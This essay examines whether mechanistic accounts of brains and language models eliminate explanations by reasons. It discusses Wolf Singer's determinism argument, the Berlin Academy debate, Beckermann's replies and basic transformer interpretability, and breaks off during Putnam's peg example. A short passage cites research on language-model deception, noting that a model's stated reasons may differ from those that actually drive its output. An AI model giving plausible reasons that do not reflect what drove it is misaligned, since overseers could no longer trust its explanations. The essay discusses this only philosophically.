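# Whether mechanistic explanations of a brain or a language model eliminate talk of its reasons

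## Reasons, causes and levels of description

People can explain an action by giving the person's reasons or by describing what happens in their brain and body. Suppose a woman has packed for a weekend away, but on Friday evening she puts her bag down and stays home because a friend is ill and will need company. A neuroscientist with good enough instruments could describe the same evening without mentioning the friend: cells in the cortex fire in a certain pattern, the activity spreads to the motor areas, signals run down the spinal cord, and the muscles of her hand let go of the strap. The two accounts rarely compete in daily life, mostly because nobody has the neural account.

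The behaviour of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can be explained in the same two ways. Suppose a user asks a model for help getting into a neighbour's email account, and it declines. One possible explanation is that the neighbour has not agreed to this. Another is that the program converted the request into long lists of numbers, performed a great many multiplications and additions on them, and calculated a higher probability for "Sorry" than for "Sure". Unlike with the woman, the low-level description already exists for the model, since whoever runs the program can look up every number in the calculation, but working out what those numbers amount to is a separate problem.

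Philosophers have long argued over whether explaining what a system does by its parts rules out explaining it by reasons. In Germany the argument became public in 2004, around the neuroscientist Wolf Singer's claim that deliberation has no special status among brain processes. Research on how language models work internally has since extended the argument to these models. Much of the disagreement comes from people using the same words in different senses, beginning with "reason".

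### Operative and stated reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes considerations that favour an action, considerations that move someone to do it, and anything else that explains it. A Chancellor may introduce a tax on sugary drinks because it will reduce obesity in children. This consideration both favours the tax and moves her to introduce it. A corrupt Chancellor may introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which moves her but does not favour the tax. Othello kills Desdemona over an infidelity that never took place, so nothing favours the killing. Her supposed infidelity moves him, and the fact that he believes in it explains why he kills her.

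A reasons explanation explains an action by the considerations the agent acted on, whether or not they were true or justified the action. "She stayed because her friend is ill" is an example. If models act for reasons at all, a model that refused a harmless question about locks because it mistook the asker for a burglar would still have acted for a reason.

People also have reasons that they do not act on. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, somebody who hoovers the house early in the morning has two reasons to do so: there will be no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. The person may act on only one of them. The operative reason is the consideration that led to the action, perhaps annoying the neighbour. The stated reason is the one the person gives when asked, perhaps the lack of time. The two can differ even if the person is not lying,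 because people can be wrong about why they acted.

A person can have two reasons for an action and act on only one of them. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that the reason the person acts on is the one that causes the action. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a paper on deception by language models, extends this point to machines, arguing that a reason can make sense of an output without being the reason for it, and that only causal evidence can show whether it is.

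Of the philosophical analyses of causation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), the one that suits experiments best is that X causes Y if, roughly, one could change Y by changing X while holding other factors fixed. Turning up the radiator warms the room, while pushing up the needle of the thermometer does not, so the radiator is a cause of the warmth and the needle isn't. The philosopher List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, applies a version of this analysis to mental states. Someone's intention to vote yes makes the difference to a raised arm if the arm would have stayed down without the intention, and would still have gone up with the intention in similar circumstances. The definition does not restrict causes to small things like neurons. Whether reasons can still contribute to an action when its physical causes are already sufficient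 is a further, hard problem.

### Mechanisms and levels

A mechanistic explanation explains what a system does by describing its parts, what they do and how they are connected. In the greenhouse effect, for example, sunlight passes through the atmosphere and warms the ground, the ground emits infrared radiation, and certain gases absorb that radiation, which keeps the heat in. The arrangement of the parts matters as much as the parts themselves, so the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science emphasizes how causes are arranged in space and time.

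A level of description is a vocabulary for describing a system. An engineer can describe a laptop as current running through microchips or as a word processor saving a file, and both descriptions are correct. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that mechanisms nest inside one another, so no single level is the mechanistic one. An account of a brain circuit treats the firing of a neuron as a simple event, but the firing has its own mechanism of ion channels that open and close. An argument against reasons therefore can't rest only on the existence of a lower-level account, because the same argument would rule out neurons.

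The usual minimum claim about how the levels relate is that the higher supervenes on the lower, meaning that there can be no difference at the higher level without some difference at the lower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a perfect forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. The copy is still a forgery and would sell for less, but it cannot differ from the original in its arrangement of colours and shapes, because that arrangement supervenes on the molecules. If reasons supervene on the physical in the same way, the woman could not have had different reasons in a world physically just like this one. The reverse need not hold, since she could presumably have stayed for the same friend with a few neurons firing a little differently.

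Supervenience is a weaker claim than it sounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost everyone accepts some version of it for the mind. This includes even followers of Descartes, who hold that the mind is not physical and need only add that laws of nature tie it to the brain. So the observation that every change in somebody's reasons comes with a change in the brain does not settle the dispute. Reduction requires supervenience, but whether supervenience is enough for reduction depends on what a reduction is required to do.

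### Explaining and explaining away

A lower-level account can either explain a higher-level one (reduction) or show it to be false (elimination). When physicists discovered that light is a form of electromagnetic radiation, they corrected many beliefs about light, but nobody concluded that light doesn't exist. Demonic possession, which people once used to explain bizarre behaviour, was eliminated, because nothing in the modern theories of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome corresponds to a malevolent spirit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* takes both cases as models of what might happen to the mind. It credits William Lycan and George Pappas (1972) with showing that the two outcomes are incompatible, since mental words either pick out nothing real or pick out states of the brain, which do exist.

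Three claims about reasons grow out of this contrast.

The elimination thesis is that, given the mechanism, statements about the system's reasons are false. On this view, the woman did not stay because of her friend, just as no demon caused a seizure. The same would be true of the model and the neighbour's email. Someone who holds this thesis has to show that nothing in the mechanism corresponds to what people meant by a reason. The existence of a mechanism cannot be enough, since light has a mechanism too and is still real.

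According to the redescription thesis, statements about reasons may be true, but they only summarise the mechanism and explain nothing further. Similarly, "three–one" is a true and convenient summary of a football match, but the score did not cause any of the goals. Eliminativists sometimes make a related claim, that science should stop using a category, without denying that its members exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of weeds, which exist in gardens but are not a useful category for botany.

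The realisation thesis is that some mechanisms are processes of weighing reasons, so the mechanistic explanation and the explanation by reasons are both true and both explain. The turning of an old adding machine's wheels explains why it shows 12, and so does the fact that it was adding 7 and 5, because turning those wheels is how it adds. On this view, some process in the woman's brain is how she weighs friend against weekend. Digestion is also a mechanism, but nobody thinks it weighs reasons, so a defender of the thesis must say which mechanisms do and give evidence that the one in question is among them.

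List favours realisation, at least for people. In this view, a low-level description of a system does not make a description of it as an agent incorrect, which counts against elimination. List adds that the agent-level description is sometimes necessary to explain what the system does, which counts against mere redescription. List leaves open how far this extends to any particular AI system. Brains and language models need not get the same verdict, so one might accept realisation for the woman and elimination for the chatbot.

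### Reasons, freedom and consciousness

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, comes close to that combination. Keshet argues that language models are fully characterised by learned mappings from inputs to probabilities, and that their outputs are not "guided by reasons". The argument also rests on the claim that nothing in a model has meaning for the model itself, just as a thermometer reading means something only to the people who read it. Keshet links acting for reasons, owning one's actions, free will and moral responsibility, so that a system without the kind of agency Keshet describes has none of them. Many discussions of brains link the same four things. It is better to consider them separately, because evidence about one may have no bearing on the others.

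Whether a system acts for reasons depends on what explains its behaviour. *Against Coercion* (2026) borrows a modest standard from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. An agent is weakly responsive to reasons if, in at least one other scenario, its inner workings would let it recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and it would act on that reason. The woman meets the standard if, for example, she would have gone on her trip had her friend called to say they were recovering. The paper holds that current language models arguably show some of this responsiveness already. A system can meet this standard even when there is much confusion about what the reasons are.

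Freedom requires more than having reasons. List counts a system as free if it is an agent with goals, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions through its own mental states. Other philosophers do not require alternatives. Martin Luther supposedly told his accusers that he could do no other. People still disagree about whether he literally could not, but hardly anyone doubts that he had reasons. Responsibility requires more than freedom. Great apes plausibly meet List's conditions for freedom, but we do not put them on trial, because they largely lack the capacity for moral thought.

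Consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the system, is a separate question. List holds that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. *Artificial Persons* (2026) cites several recent authors who separate moral agency or welfare from consciousness, including Semler (2024), who holds that the core capacities of a moral agent do not require experience. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* likewise defines agency without appealing to human-like consciousness or a theory of free will. Some philosophers disagree and hold that only a conscious system can have a goal or a thought about anything. If they are right, a model without experience has no reasons, whatever its circuits look like. But their view needs its own argument, because it does not follow from the discovery of a mechanism.

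### What is inside a language model

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). The program picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In training, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, until its predictions fit a huge body of human writing. Further training then shapes it into an assistant. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the designers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. People therefore have to investigate what a model has learned, even though they built it.

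Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that works in layers. At each token's position the model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. One component, attention, brings in information from other positions in the text. Another, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms what is already there. After L layers the list is

h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

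where h_0 stands for the token itself, a_k for what attention adds in layer k, and m_k for what the MLP adds. (The formula leaves out some rescaling.) Because everything is a sum, researchers can ask how much each component contributed. The numbers that the model computes for a particular text are its activations. They change with every input, while the parameters stay put once training is over. Loosely, parameters are to activations as the wiring of a brain is to its firing.

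Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour by its internal representations and computations. The obvious starting point was the single artificial neuron, one unit in an MLP, but neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to a concept and affect behaviour connected with it. A list of d activations, h_1 to h_d, is a point in a space of d dimensions. In the simplest case, a feature is a direction φ in that space, given by fixed weights φ_1 to φ_d, and the weighted sum φ_1h_1 + φ_2h_2 + … + φ_dh_d measures how strongly the feature is present.

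A space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. The superposition hypothesis is that models use this to store many more features than they have dimensions, though this causes some interference. The idea that directions are the right units in general is also still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues report exceptions to it.

Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction in the activations, from its content, the thing represented. The word "feature" can refer to either. A reason is a consideration, for instance that the email account belongs to somebody else, so it is a kind of content. Since the network's arithmetic operates on vehicles, finding a reason in the network requires connecting a vehicle to its content.

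A circuit is a part of the network's computation whose elements together produce some behaviour. Researchers draw it as a graph, with components or features as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is the closest thing in a language model to the mechanism of an action.

Researchers can read activations or intervene on them. To read them, they often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the activations. A probe might learn to tell requests about the user's own account from requests about someone else's. Its success would show that the activations contain this information, but not that the refusal depends on it, since a network can carry information that it never uses for the task. To test for that dependence, researchers have to intervene. They erase the feature, strengthen it, or paste in the activations from a different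 request, and then see whether the model still refuses.

Barez and colleagues ask for two kinds of evidence before saying that a neuron stands for "blue". The neuron should be active at the word and inactive elsewhere, and changing it should shift the output towards or away from blue things. Even a neuron that meets both conditions may be one of several routes to the same behaviour. If a model still refuses requests after researchers erase a feature, the feature may have played no part in the refusal, or another route may have taken over.

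## Singer's argument that deliberation has no special status

Wolf Singer, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt, argued that decisions people think through have the same standing as those they make without thinking. He held that both arise in the same tissue by the same kind of process, and that neither could have gone otherwise at that moment. Most people, however, regard the decisions they think through as more their own. The woman who stays at home for her sick friend would say that she weighed things up and decided, but she would hardly say that about which foot she first put on the stairs.

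### The debate in Berlin

Randolf Menzel, who studies the brains of insects, summed up what neuroscientists thought about free will for a session of the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences on 27 June 2003 (Menzel, Mittelstraß and colleagues, 2004, *Zur Freiheit des Willens*, "On the Freedom of the Will"). According to his summary, every process in the brain has a cause, and people often credit themselves with having willed an action only after they have performed it. Menzel added that it was too early to expect anything conclusive from neuroscience about the will, because the field did not have even the beginnings of a theory of how brains do what they do.

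Singer missed that session but opened the next one, on 2 July 2004, with a talk. The philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin responded, and twelve other members joined the discussion. *Zur Freiheit des Willens II* (Mittelstraß, Menzel and colleagues, 2006) contains the talks and the discussion. Singer's position was clear from the title of one of his essays, which translates as "Wiring pins us down: we should stop talking about freedom". Von Wachter (2012) cites the essay in *Kein Gehirnereignis kann ein späteres festlegen* ("No Brain Event Can Fix a Later One").

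### The argument step by step

Singer, in *Entscheidungsgrundlagen* ("Foundations of Decisions"), a manuscript of eight pages, gives the argument in its most compact form. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, works on the same principles everywhere.
2. Consciously weighing arguments is a process in the cortex, and so is deciding unconsciously.
3. Unconscious deciding is deterministic: the brain's wiring and its state a moment earlier fix the outcome.
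4. Conscious weighing is therefore deterministic in the same way.
5. So it is doubtful whether we should rank decisions as unfree, somewhat freer and wholly free. They differ only in where their variables come from and how the brain negotiates them.

Singer uses "variables" to mean everything that goes into a decision, from blood sugar to a remembered promise. He offers little defence of determinism about unconscious decisions in the manuscript because he assumes his readers already accept it. Most of the evidence concerns the first two steps.

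Singer argues mainly from evolution that the cortex is uniform. In simple animals, he says, researchers can trace behaviour to the nerve cells without a gap and can partly predict it. Evolution kept what worked, so a snail's nerve cells function on the same principles as those in the human cortex, and a rat's cortex is hard to tell from a person's even under a microscope. *Selbsterfahrung und neurobiologische Fremdbeschreibung* ("Self-Experience and Neurobiological Description from Outside"), which repeats much of the manuscript word for word, adds that the areas of the human cortex have nearly the same fine structure. Singer infers that they have the same kind of wiring and apply the same processing algorithms. An area at the back of the head handles vision because it receives signals from the eyes, rather than because its tissue is special.

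If cortical tissue is so uniform, the abilities that set humans apart must come from how much cortex there is and how its areas connect. A cortical cell receives 10,000 to 20,000 inputs, mostly from other cortical cells. The newer areas take their input from older areas instead of the senses, and process it the same way. Singer suggests that this is how a brain came to represent its own states and, eventually, to reflect on them.

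At the Academy, the biophysicist Alfred Gierer objected to so smooth a history. He pointed out that rare genetic changes could have altered the brain qualitatively, and that majority opinion among scientists is not the same as fact. The psychologist Frank Rösler, who largely agreed with Singer, observed that scientists can predict the behaviour of the sea slug Aplysia very well but are nowhere near doing so for a person. Singer conceded in the same discussion that nobody would ever fully predict a person's next action from the state of their brain. His claim that the known principles suffice is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

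The evidence that conscious deliberation happens in the cortex is more direct. Children gain new abilities as their brains mature. They begin to remember where they learned something, for instance, when certain prefrontal structures mature. Brain imaging shows that particular cortical regions become active when people empathise or imagine things. Since this activity could merely accompany those abilities, Singer adds evidence from brain damage. When an injury destroys a region, the person loses the corresponding ability and keeps others. He argues that cultural phenomena, such as a bad conscience or disapproval of unfair behaviour, also depend on particular neural structures, and that a request activates certain regions much as an ordinary sensory stimulus does.

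Brain damage would impair thinking even if an immaterial mind did the thinking through the brain, just as a pianist plays badly on a broken piano. Singer therefore argues separately against an immaterial mind. Such a mind would have to supply energy to move neurons, he says, but anything that has energy is physical and obeys physical laws. He also rejects the compromise that the brain makes our free decisions but somehow escapes neural determinism when it does so, because nobody has explained how it could. On his view, anyone who accepts that conscious deliberation is a neural process must treat it as determined, like other neural processes.

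### A decision with no umpire

Singer describes a decision as a competition between patterns of activity that arise in dozens of separate but closely connected brain areas and cannot all last. The patterns interact until the network settles into a stable state, which an observer sees as an intention or an action. No central controller chooses the winning pattern, and anatomists have found no command centre in the brain. The wiring and the state of the whole brain immediately beforehand determine which pattern prevails. If several next states are equally likely, random fluctuations in the signals can determine which one occurs.

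The brain settles much smaller matters than a cancelled weekend in this way. To see an object in a cluttered room, the visual system has to assign each contour to the object or the background, and in the Academy talk Singer treats this as the same sort of neural process as choosing a move in chess. He also thinks a settled state must carry some mark that distinguishes it from the activity that led up to it. His group in Frankfurt proposed that this mark is synchrony, meaning the participating neurons fire in time with one another.

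An experiment by the biologist Francisco Varela fits this proposal. Varela recorded the electrical activity of people's brains as they looked at black-and-white pictures, some of which they could recognise as faces in profile. Whenever they recognised a face, highly synchronous waves of about 40 hertz appeared over the visual areas for roughly a fifth of a second. These waves did not appear when they recognised nothing. After a face was recognised, a different synchronous pattern followed over the motor areas as they prepared to press a button. Because the experiment only tested recognition, Singer's claim that weighing a friend against a weekend ends in the same kind of state is still a hypothesis.

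In Singer's account, conscious deliberation has limited influence and begins only after attention has determined which variables become conscious. Another competition determines where attention goes. A hungry person walking down a street, for example, will notice the smell of the bakery and miss the perfume shop. The considerations that do become conscious may not settle the decision. People usually don't notice this, because the winning state tends to be the one in which conscious and unconscious variables fit together best. Sometimes the two conflict and the conscious variables lose, and people then say they did something they didn't really want to do. Sometimes people invent a reason afterwards, as split-brain patients do, and Singer remarks that nobody knows what share of the reasons people give for everyday decisions is invented.

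Singer thinks this also explains why we feel free. We are unaware of the processes that prepare a decision, so the decision seems to have no cause when we become conscious of it. He traces the conviction that we could have acted otherwise to upbringing. Parents tell small children to do one thing and not another, and threaten to punish them if they disobey, which implies that the children could do either. Children learn this too early to remember learning it, so as adults they think they have always known it. This account of the belief's origin is plausible, but even if it is right, the belief could still be true.

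### The tumour and the question of blame

Singer draws practical conclusions from the case of an offender who seems to have acted in full awareness and whom a court holds fully responsible. Doctors then happen to find a tumour in the offender's frontal lobe, in structures that people need to recall the social rules they have learned. In the version Singer told at the Academy, the convict goes to hospital with a headache and a neurologist thinks of ordering a scan. The tumour has cut the pathways between the stored rules and the structures that control action, so the court would now be lenient.

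But Singer argues that the same fault can have causes that no scanner shows. Genes may have produced wiring that makes social rules hard to store or retrieve. The offender may have learned the rules too late, learned deviant ones, or never properly developed the capacity for rational weighing. Singer sees no neurobiological ground for treating this offender very differently from one with a visible lesion. "Nobody can be other than he is," he concludes. He hopes that this insight will make us kinder to people who had the bad luck to reach adulthood with such a brain. In the discussion he asked only that both offenders be treated with equal leniency or equal severity.

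Singer does not want to abolish sanctions. He thinks society must go on judging behaviour, educating, rewarding and punishing, and may lock people up to protect itself if all that fails. The whole person would still have to answer for what they feel, think and do, including the unconscious factors involved. Courts now punish offenders more severely for knowingly breaking a rule, on the grounds that conscious decisions are freer. Singer expects this practice to change little, though its justification would no longer appeal to degrees of freedom. The theologian Richard Schröder, who had lived in East Germany, did not see why any of this should make people kinder. He said that in his experience, those who believed that circumstances determine thinking wanted to remove or reprogram people who thought wrongly, and Singer replied that we already do that.

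The tumour case shows that a defect's visibility should not matter, but it is less clear that every offence involves a defect. Singer reasons that an offender's brain must differ from other people's, or he would not have committed the offence. If the mental supervenes on the physical, that is true, but so must the brains of any two people who choose different desserts. The tumour excuses the offender because it cuts off his access to the rules, so they cannot influence what he does. The brain of an offender who could recall the rules and broke them for money differs from a law-abiding person's in another way. This distinction is compatible with everything Singer says about neurons, and the lawyer Wolfgang Schön suggested much the same one at the Academy, between people who weigh legal norms when deciding what to do and people who no longer can.

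The American neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky made a similar case in *Determined* (2023), arguing that everything people do results from their biology and environment, neither of which they choose. He too concludes that nobody deserves blame, although society may still restrain dangerous people.

### What Singer concedes

Singer accepts that conscious and unconscious decisions work differently in some respects. In the Academy talk, he says that unconscious deciding probably takes in a very large number of variables but handles them crudely, in a competition with a single winner. Conscious decisions use different algorithms and often follow learned rules, including the rules of logic, so they can handle higher-order conditional dependencies, which unconscious deciding presumably can't. For example, the woman can work out that she could still catch a train if her friend's sister arrives on Saturday,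 unless the sister brings the children, in which case her friend will need more help.

All the variables in a conscious decision have to fit into short-term memory, which holds only four to seven items. Singer therefore does not think conscious decisions are always better, and mentions that an experienced doctor's eye is sometimes more accurate than a rational analysis of incomplete measurements. Another advantage he sees in conscious decisions is that people can communicate their reasons. Others can then judge those reasons and assign responsibility based on them, which Singer supposes helped complex societies to develop.

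Singer holds that all cortical areas apply the same algorithms, but he also concedes that conscious decisions follow different ones. These claims are in some tension, though both can be true if "algorithm" refers to different levels, as when the same processor runs a chess program and a spellchecker. But then the uniformity of the cortex supports less than it seemed to. If determinism holds for whatever the cortex does, it holds for deliberation too, but deliberation and habit may still differ in other respects, such as whether a good argument can change the outcome.

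In the longer essay, Singer calls cognitive performances emergent, meaning that they arise from neural processes, which explain them causally, but are not identical with those processes. At the Academy he defended using two vocabularies side by side. He argued that a neuron does not fly, but a group of neurons can organise the movements that make a bird fly, and anyone who wants to explain flight has to describe it first. When a psychologist challenged him about reducing the mind to the brain, he withdrew the word "reduce" and said he wanted to explain mental phenomena by underlying processes, not make them disappear.

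### Freedom rather than reasons

Given these concessions, Singer should not be read as an eliminativist about reasons. He lists other people's commands, wishes and arguments among the factors that fix a decision. He told the Academy that every argument, however rational and abstract, must ultimately show up as neural activity, because otherwise it could not affect behaviour. This is nearly the opposite of the elimination thesis, since it implies that arguments do affect behaviour. He also says that people are right to experience themselves as authors of their decisions, since no one else could be the author.

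The realisation thesis fits these passages best, since Singer calls the neural competition a process of weighing and means this literally. The redescription thesis remains a possible reading because he doesn't say clearly whether the higher level explains anything that the lower leaves out. If neural activity causes both the woman's thought of her friend and the loosening of her hand on the strap, the thought might be a by-product with no effects of its own. His remark about arguments taking effect suggests otherwise, but he made it in a discussion and didn't develop it in detail.

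Singer does want to eliminate freedom. He writes that, if his interpretation is right, our experience of being free is an illusion. He expects people to live with this as they live with the sunrise, which they write poems about while knowing that the Earth turns. The freedom he means is a will that precedes all neural processes and has no cause itself. People who say that the woman stayed because her friend was ill need not believe in such a will. They are saying what moved her, and her friend's illness could have moved her in a fully deterministic world.

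Singer's argument threatens reasons at only one point, where he says that conscious motives may not have been the decisive ones. This casts doubt on the reasons people state, but whether the doubt is justified is an empirical question to settle case by case. The doubt doesn't depend on the uniformity of the cortex or on determinism, and it would be just as serious if an immaterial soul made our decisions and sometimes misreported why.

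### Whether the argument needs determinism

Nida-Rümelin attacked the determinism directly in the Academy talk that answered Singer's. Even if neurophysiology could one day describe every mental process and explain it causally, he argued, it would not follow that the brain is completely deterministic, in the sense that its state at one time and the laws of nature allow only one continuation. Not even Newton's laws give a single continuation under all conditions, because their equations break down in situations called singularities. Modern physics is even less able to guarantee one, and he saw no reason why neurophysiology should have solved the problem. He concluded that we do not know whether the brain is deterministic.

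Later philosophers have agreed with him on this point. Von Wachter reports that Mark Balaguer (2009) found no empirical or a priori grounds for assuming determinism or for ruling out chance processes in the brain. Von Wachter goes further and holds that no event can force a later one to happen, since something might always intervene, as when rain puts out a lit fuse. He grants, however, that all our decisions might still result from brain processes. Some determinists never relied on evidence, so the lack of it would not trouble them. The psychologist Wolfgang Prinz, whom von Wachter quotes, held that nobody needs brain research to establish determinism, since science assumes that everything has causes. But a cause can leave the outcome partly to chance, so that assumption doesn't establish determinism either.

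Singer is less strictly deterministic in his texts than in his slogans. He accepts that random fluctuations can decide between equally likely states, and he describes his predictions for simple animals as probabilistic. He adds that it is generally impossible to predict a strongly nonlinear system even with complete knowledge of its variables, though this unpredictability is compatible with determinism.

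Roth, who was on Singer's side, thought neurobiologists did not need to assume complete determinism and made unnecessary trouble for themselves by doing so. He said that neural noise in the frontal lobes increases when people face complex problems, very probably because some randomness makes them more creative. In his view, neurobiologists need only maintain that the conscious, thinking self does not decide alone.

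Singer's argument is more modest and much harder to resist without determinism. Conscious weighing is a neural process, and like other neural processes it has causes and perhaps some noise. Noise doesn't bring back the freedom that Singer denies, because an action that depends on a random fluctuation is no more under a person's control than one that doesn't. But without determinism he loses the claim that nobody could have acted otherwise. He calls it trivial that people do what they do because they could not do anything else at that moment, since otherwise they would have acted differently. This inference is too quick, because somebody who took the bus may well have been able to take the train. The psychologist Leo Montada asked how brain research could ever prove that the alternative a person chose was the only one open to them, and thought that it could not.

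A proof of determinism would not have ended the dispute. Singer and Nida-Rümelin agreed that a fully deterministic theory of the brain would threaten our picture of ourselves, but Nida-Rümelin estimated that 80 to 85 per cent of philosophers deny this. Roth was unconvinced by these philosophers' attempts to reconcile freedom with determinism. But he also insisted that the conscious self is not merely a by-product of the brain, and that people behave quite differently when they reflect than when they act on gut feeling.

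## The reply that higher-level differences must be explained

The most direct reply to Singer can start from Roth's remark that people behave quite differently when they reflect than when they act on gut feeling. If deliberate and impulsive decisions lead to different behaviour, something has to explain the difference, and the fact that neurons produce both kinds of decision cannot explain it.

Suppose a man in a supermarket queue grabs a bar of chocolate. Had his wife reminded him just then that they had three bars at home, he would have grabbed it anyway. The woman who stayed with her sick friend would have gone on her trip if the friend's sister had offered to come instead. The reply builds on this contrast:

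1. Deliberate decisions typically change when the relevant considerations change, and impulsive ones typically don't.
2. The mental supervenes on the physical, so this difference has a counterpart in the brain.
3. "Both are neural processes" names something that the decisions share, and what two things share cannot explain how they differ.
4. An account that does explain the difference must therefore say which neural processes respond to considerations and which do not.

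If this is right, a finished neuroscience of decisions will still mention considerations, which is bad news for the elimination thesis.

The word "typically" matters in the first step because some unconscious decisions respond to considerations and some conscious ones don't. A goalkeeper dives without deliberating but would have dived the other way for a different shot, while some people deliberate for weeks towards a conclusion that nothing could have changed.

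Singer can hardly object to the second step, since he infers from an offender's unusual behaviour that the offender's brain must be unusual. His philosophical critics often accept it too. Holm Tetens, for instance, grants that all conscious mental activity depends on activity in the brain and considers the evidence for this overwhelming.

The reply has force against the third step. A doctor who wants to know why only one of two patients has a fever learns nothing from the fact that both consist of cells. Singer's comparison between recognising an object and choosing a chess move may well hold at the level of competing activity patterns. But a chess player who notices that her queen is under attack will choose another move, whereas people who learn that the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are equally long still see one as longer. Singer's concession that conscious decisions follow different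 algorithms begins to explain this difference.

### The colleague's phone call

The philosopher Ansgar Beckermann made this reply in several papers against Singer, Roth and Prinz. He doesn't dispute their neuroscience, and writes in *Freier Wille* ("Free Will", 2006) that he is convinced neural processes determine all our decisions and actions.

Beckermann (2005), in *Biologie und Freiheit* ("Biology and Freedom"), describes lying in bed after his alarm has gone off, an hour before a faculty meeting. He was up late, and just as he is deciding to stay in bed, a colleague rings to say that he must come because there is an important vote today and his could be decisive. Such a call can obviously affect his decision, or she wouldn't have rung. Beckermann concludes that either some decisions do not rest on neural processes, or arguments can influence some neural processes. Since he thinks that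 all decisions rest on neural processes, he accepts the second option.

The call alone does not prove this, because the ringing could have got him out of bed whatever his colleague said. The argument needs to compare calls with different messages. He would presumably have gone back to sleep if his colleague had said that the meeting was only about parking, even though the phone had rung just as loudly.

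Beckermann uses edge detectors to answer the objection that neurons can respond only to electrical and chemical signals, never to an argument. These groups of neurons in the visual system, discovered by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, fire much faster when an edge tilted at, say, 30 degrees appears at a certain place in the visual field. Each neuron receives only signals from other cells, but the wiring makes those signals arrive when such an edge is in front of the eye, so the neurons respond to the edge as well. Other groups of neurons respond to faces or gestures.

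Beckermann then moves from edges to meanings. A brain reacts differently to a shout of "fire" ("Feuer") and a shout of "free beer" ("Freibier"). The difference in sound doesn't seem to explain this, because the brain probably reacts to "it's burning" ("Es brennt") much as it does to "fire", which sounds nothing like it but shares its meaning. He likewise thinks the best explanation of his getting up is that the neural processes behind it responded to what his colleague meant, including the argument she gave.

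This is a thought experiment, and a sceptic could object that a dog can learn to run outside at both phrases without understanding either. New sentences make a better test. Someone who hears "the curtains have caught" for the first time will also run outside, but will stay seated if an actor says it on stage.

Beckermann applies the same reasoning to Benjamin Libet's experiments, which he takes to be his opponents' main evidence. Libet asked people to bend a finger whenever they liked and to note the position of a fast-moving dot on a clock when they first felt the urge. They felt it about 0.2 seconds before the movement, but electrical signs of preparation appeared in the brain 0.5 to 0.7 seconds before it. Prinz, Roth and Singer inferred that the brain decides before the person does. Beckermann, in *Neuronale Determiniertheit und Freiheit* ("Neural Determination and Freedom"), replies that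 this is to be expected if deliberating is itself a neural process, since the earlier activity may be the person making up their mind. He adds that often only the result of a cognitive process becomes conscious. Libet's participants had little to deliberate about, though, because he had told them to let the urge come by itself, without planning. So his results can't show whether the activity that precedes a harder decision responds to reasons.

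### What the electrons leave out

Beckermann uses a 4-bit adder chip to show how a single process can be both the firing of neurons and the weighing of reasons. The chip has five outputs and two sets of four inputs. An engineer can describe it as a collection of transistors that output certain voltages when they receive certain voltages, or as a machine for adding two numbers.

Let a high voltage stand for 1 and a low one for 0. Each set of four lines is then a binary number, whose digits are worth 8, 4, 2 and 1. In effect, the chip adds column by column from the right, as people do on paper. In each column there are three digits to combine: one from each number and the carry from the column before. The output is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and a 1 carries over to the next column if at least two of them are. With 0101 (five) and 0011 (three), the sum goes like this:

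| Value of the column | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second number | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Carry from the right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Output | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nothing carries over from the leftmost column, so the fifth output is 0 and the result is 01000, or eight. If someone changes the second number to 0100 (four), the only carry comes from the column worth 4, and the result is 01001, or nine.

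An account at the level of electrons explains both results. It covers which transistors the input voltages switch on, where current flows as a result, and why each output line ends up high or low. The chip has eight input lines, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs, and an engineer could write out such an account for each one. Together, these accounts would explain everything the chip does.

But nine of those 256 inputs, including six plus two and one plus seven, lead to 01000. The current takes a different route each time, and nine separate histories don't show what the inputs have in common, that they all add up to eight. Another adder may use a different kind of transistor, and an old adding machine has wheels instead of transistors, but all of them turn five and three into eight. The 256 histories of the first chip are useless for predicting what the wheels will do, but anyone who knows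 that the wheels belong to an adding machine can predict it.

Much the same is true of people. Suppose the colleague rings ten professors and eight of them get up. Their brains are wired differently and go through different sequences of firing. A neuroscientist may notice little that the eight sequences have in common, except that all eight professors heard about the vote and thought it mattered. Beckermann says only that people can describe the brain, too, at several levels, not that the brain is a computer.

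### A square peg and two black boxes

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the point about explanation with an even simpler object in *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975). A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch high. A cubical peg with sides of 15/16 inch goes through the square hole but not the round one.

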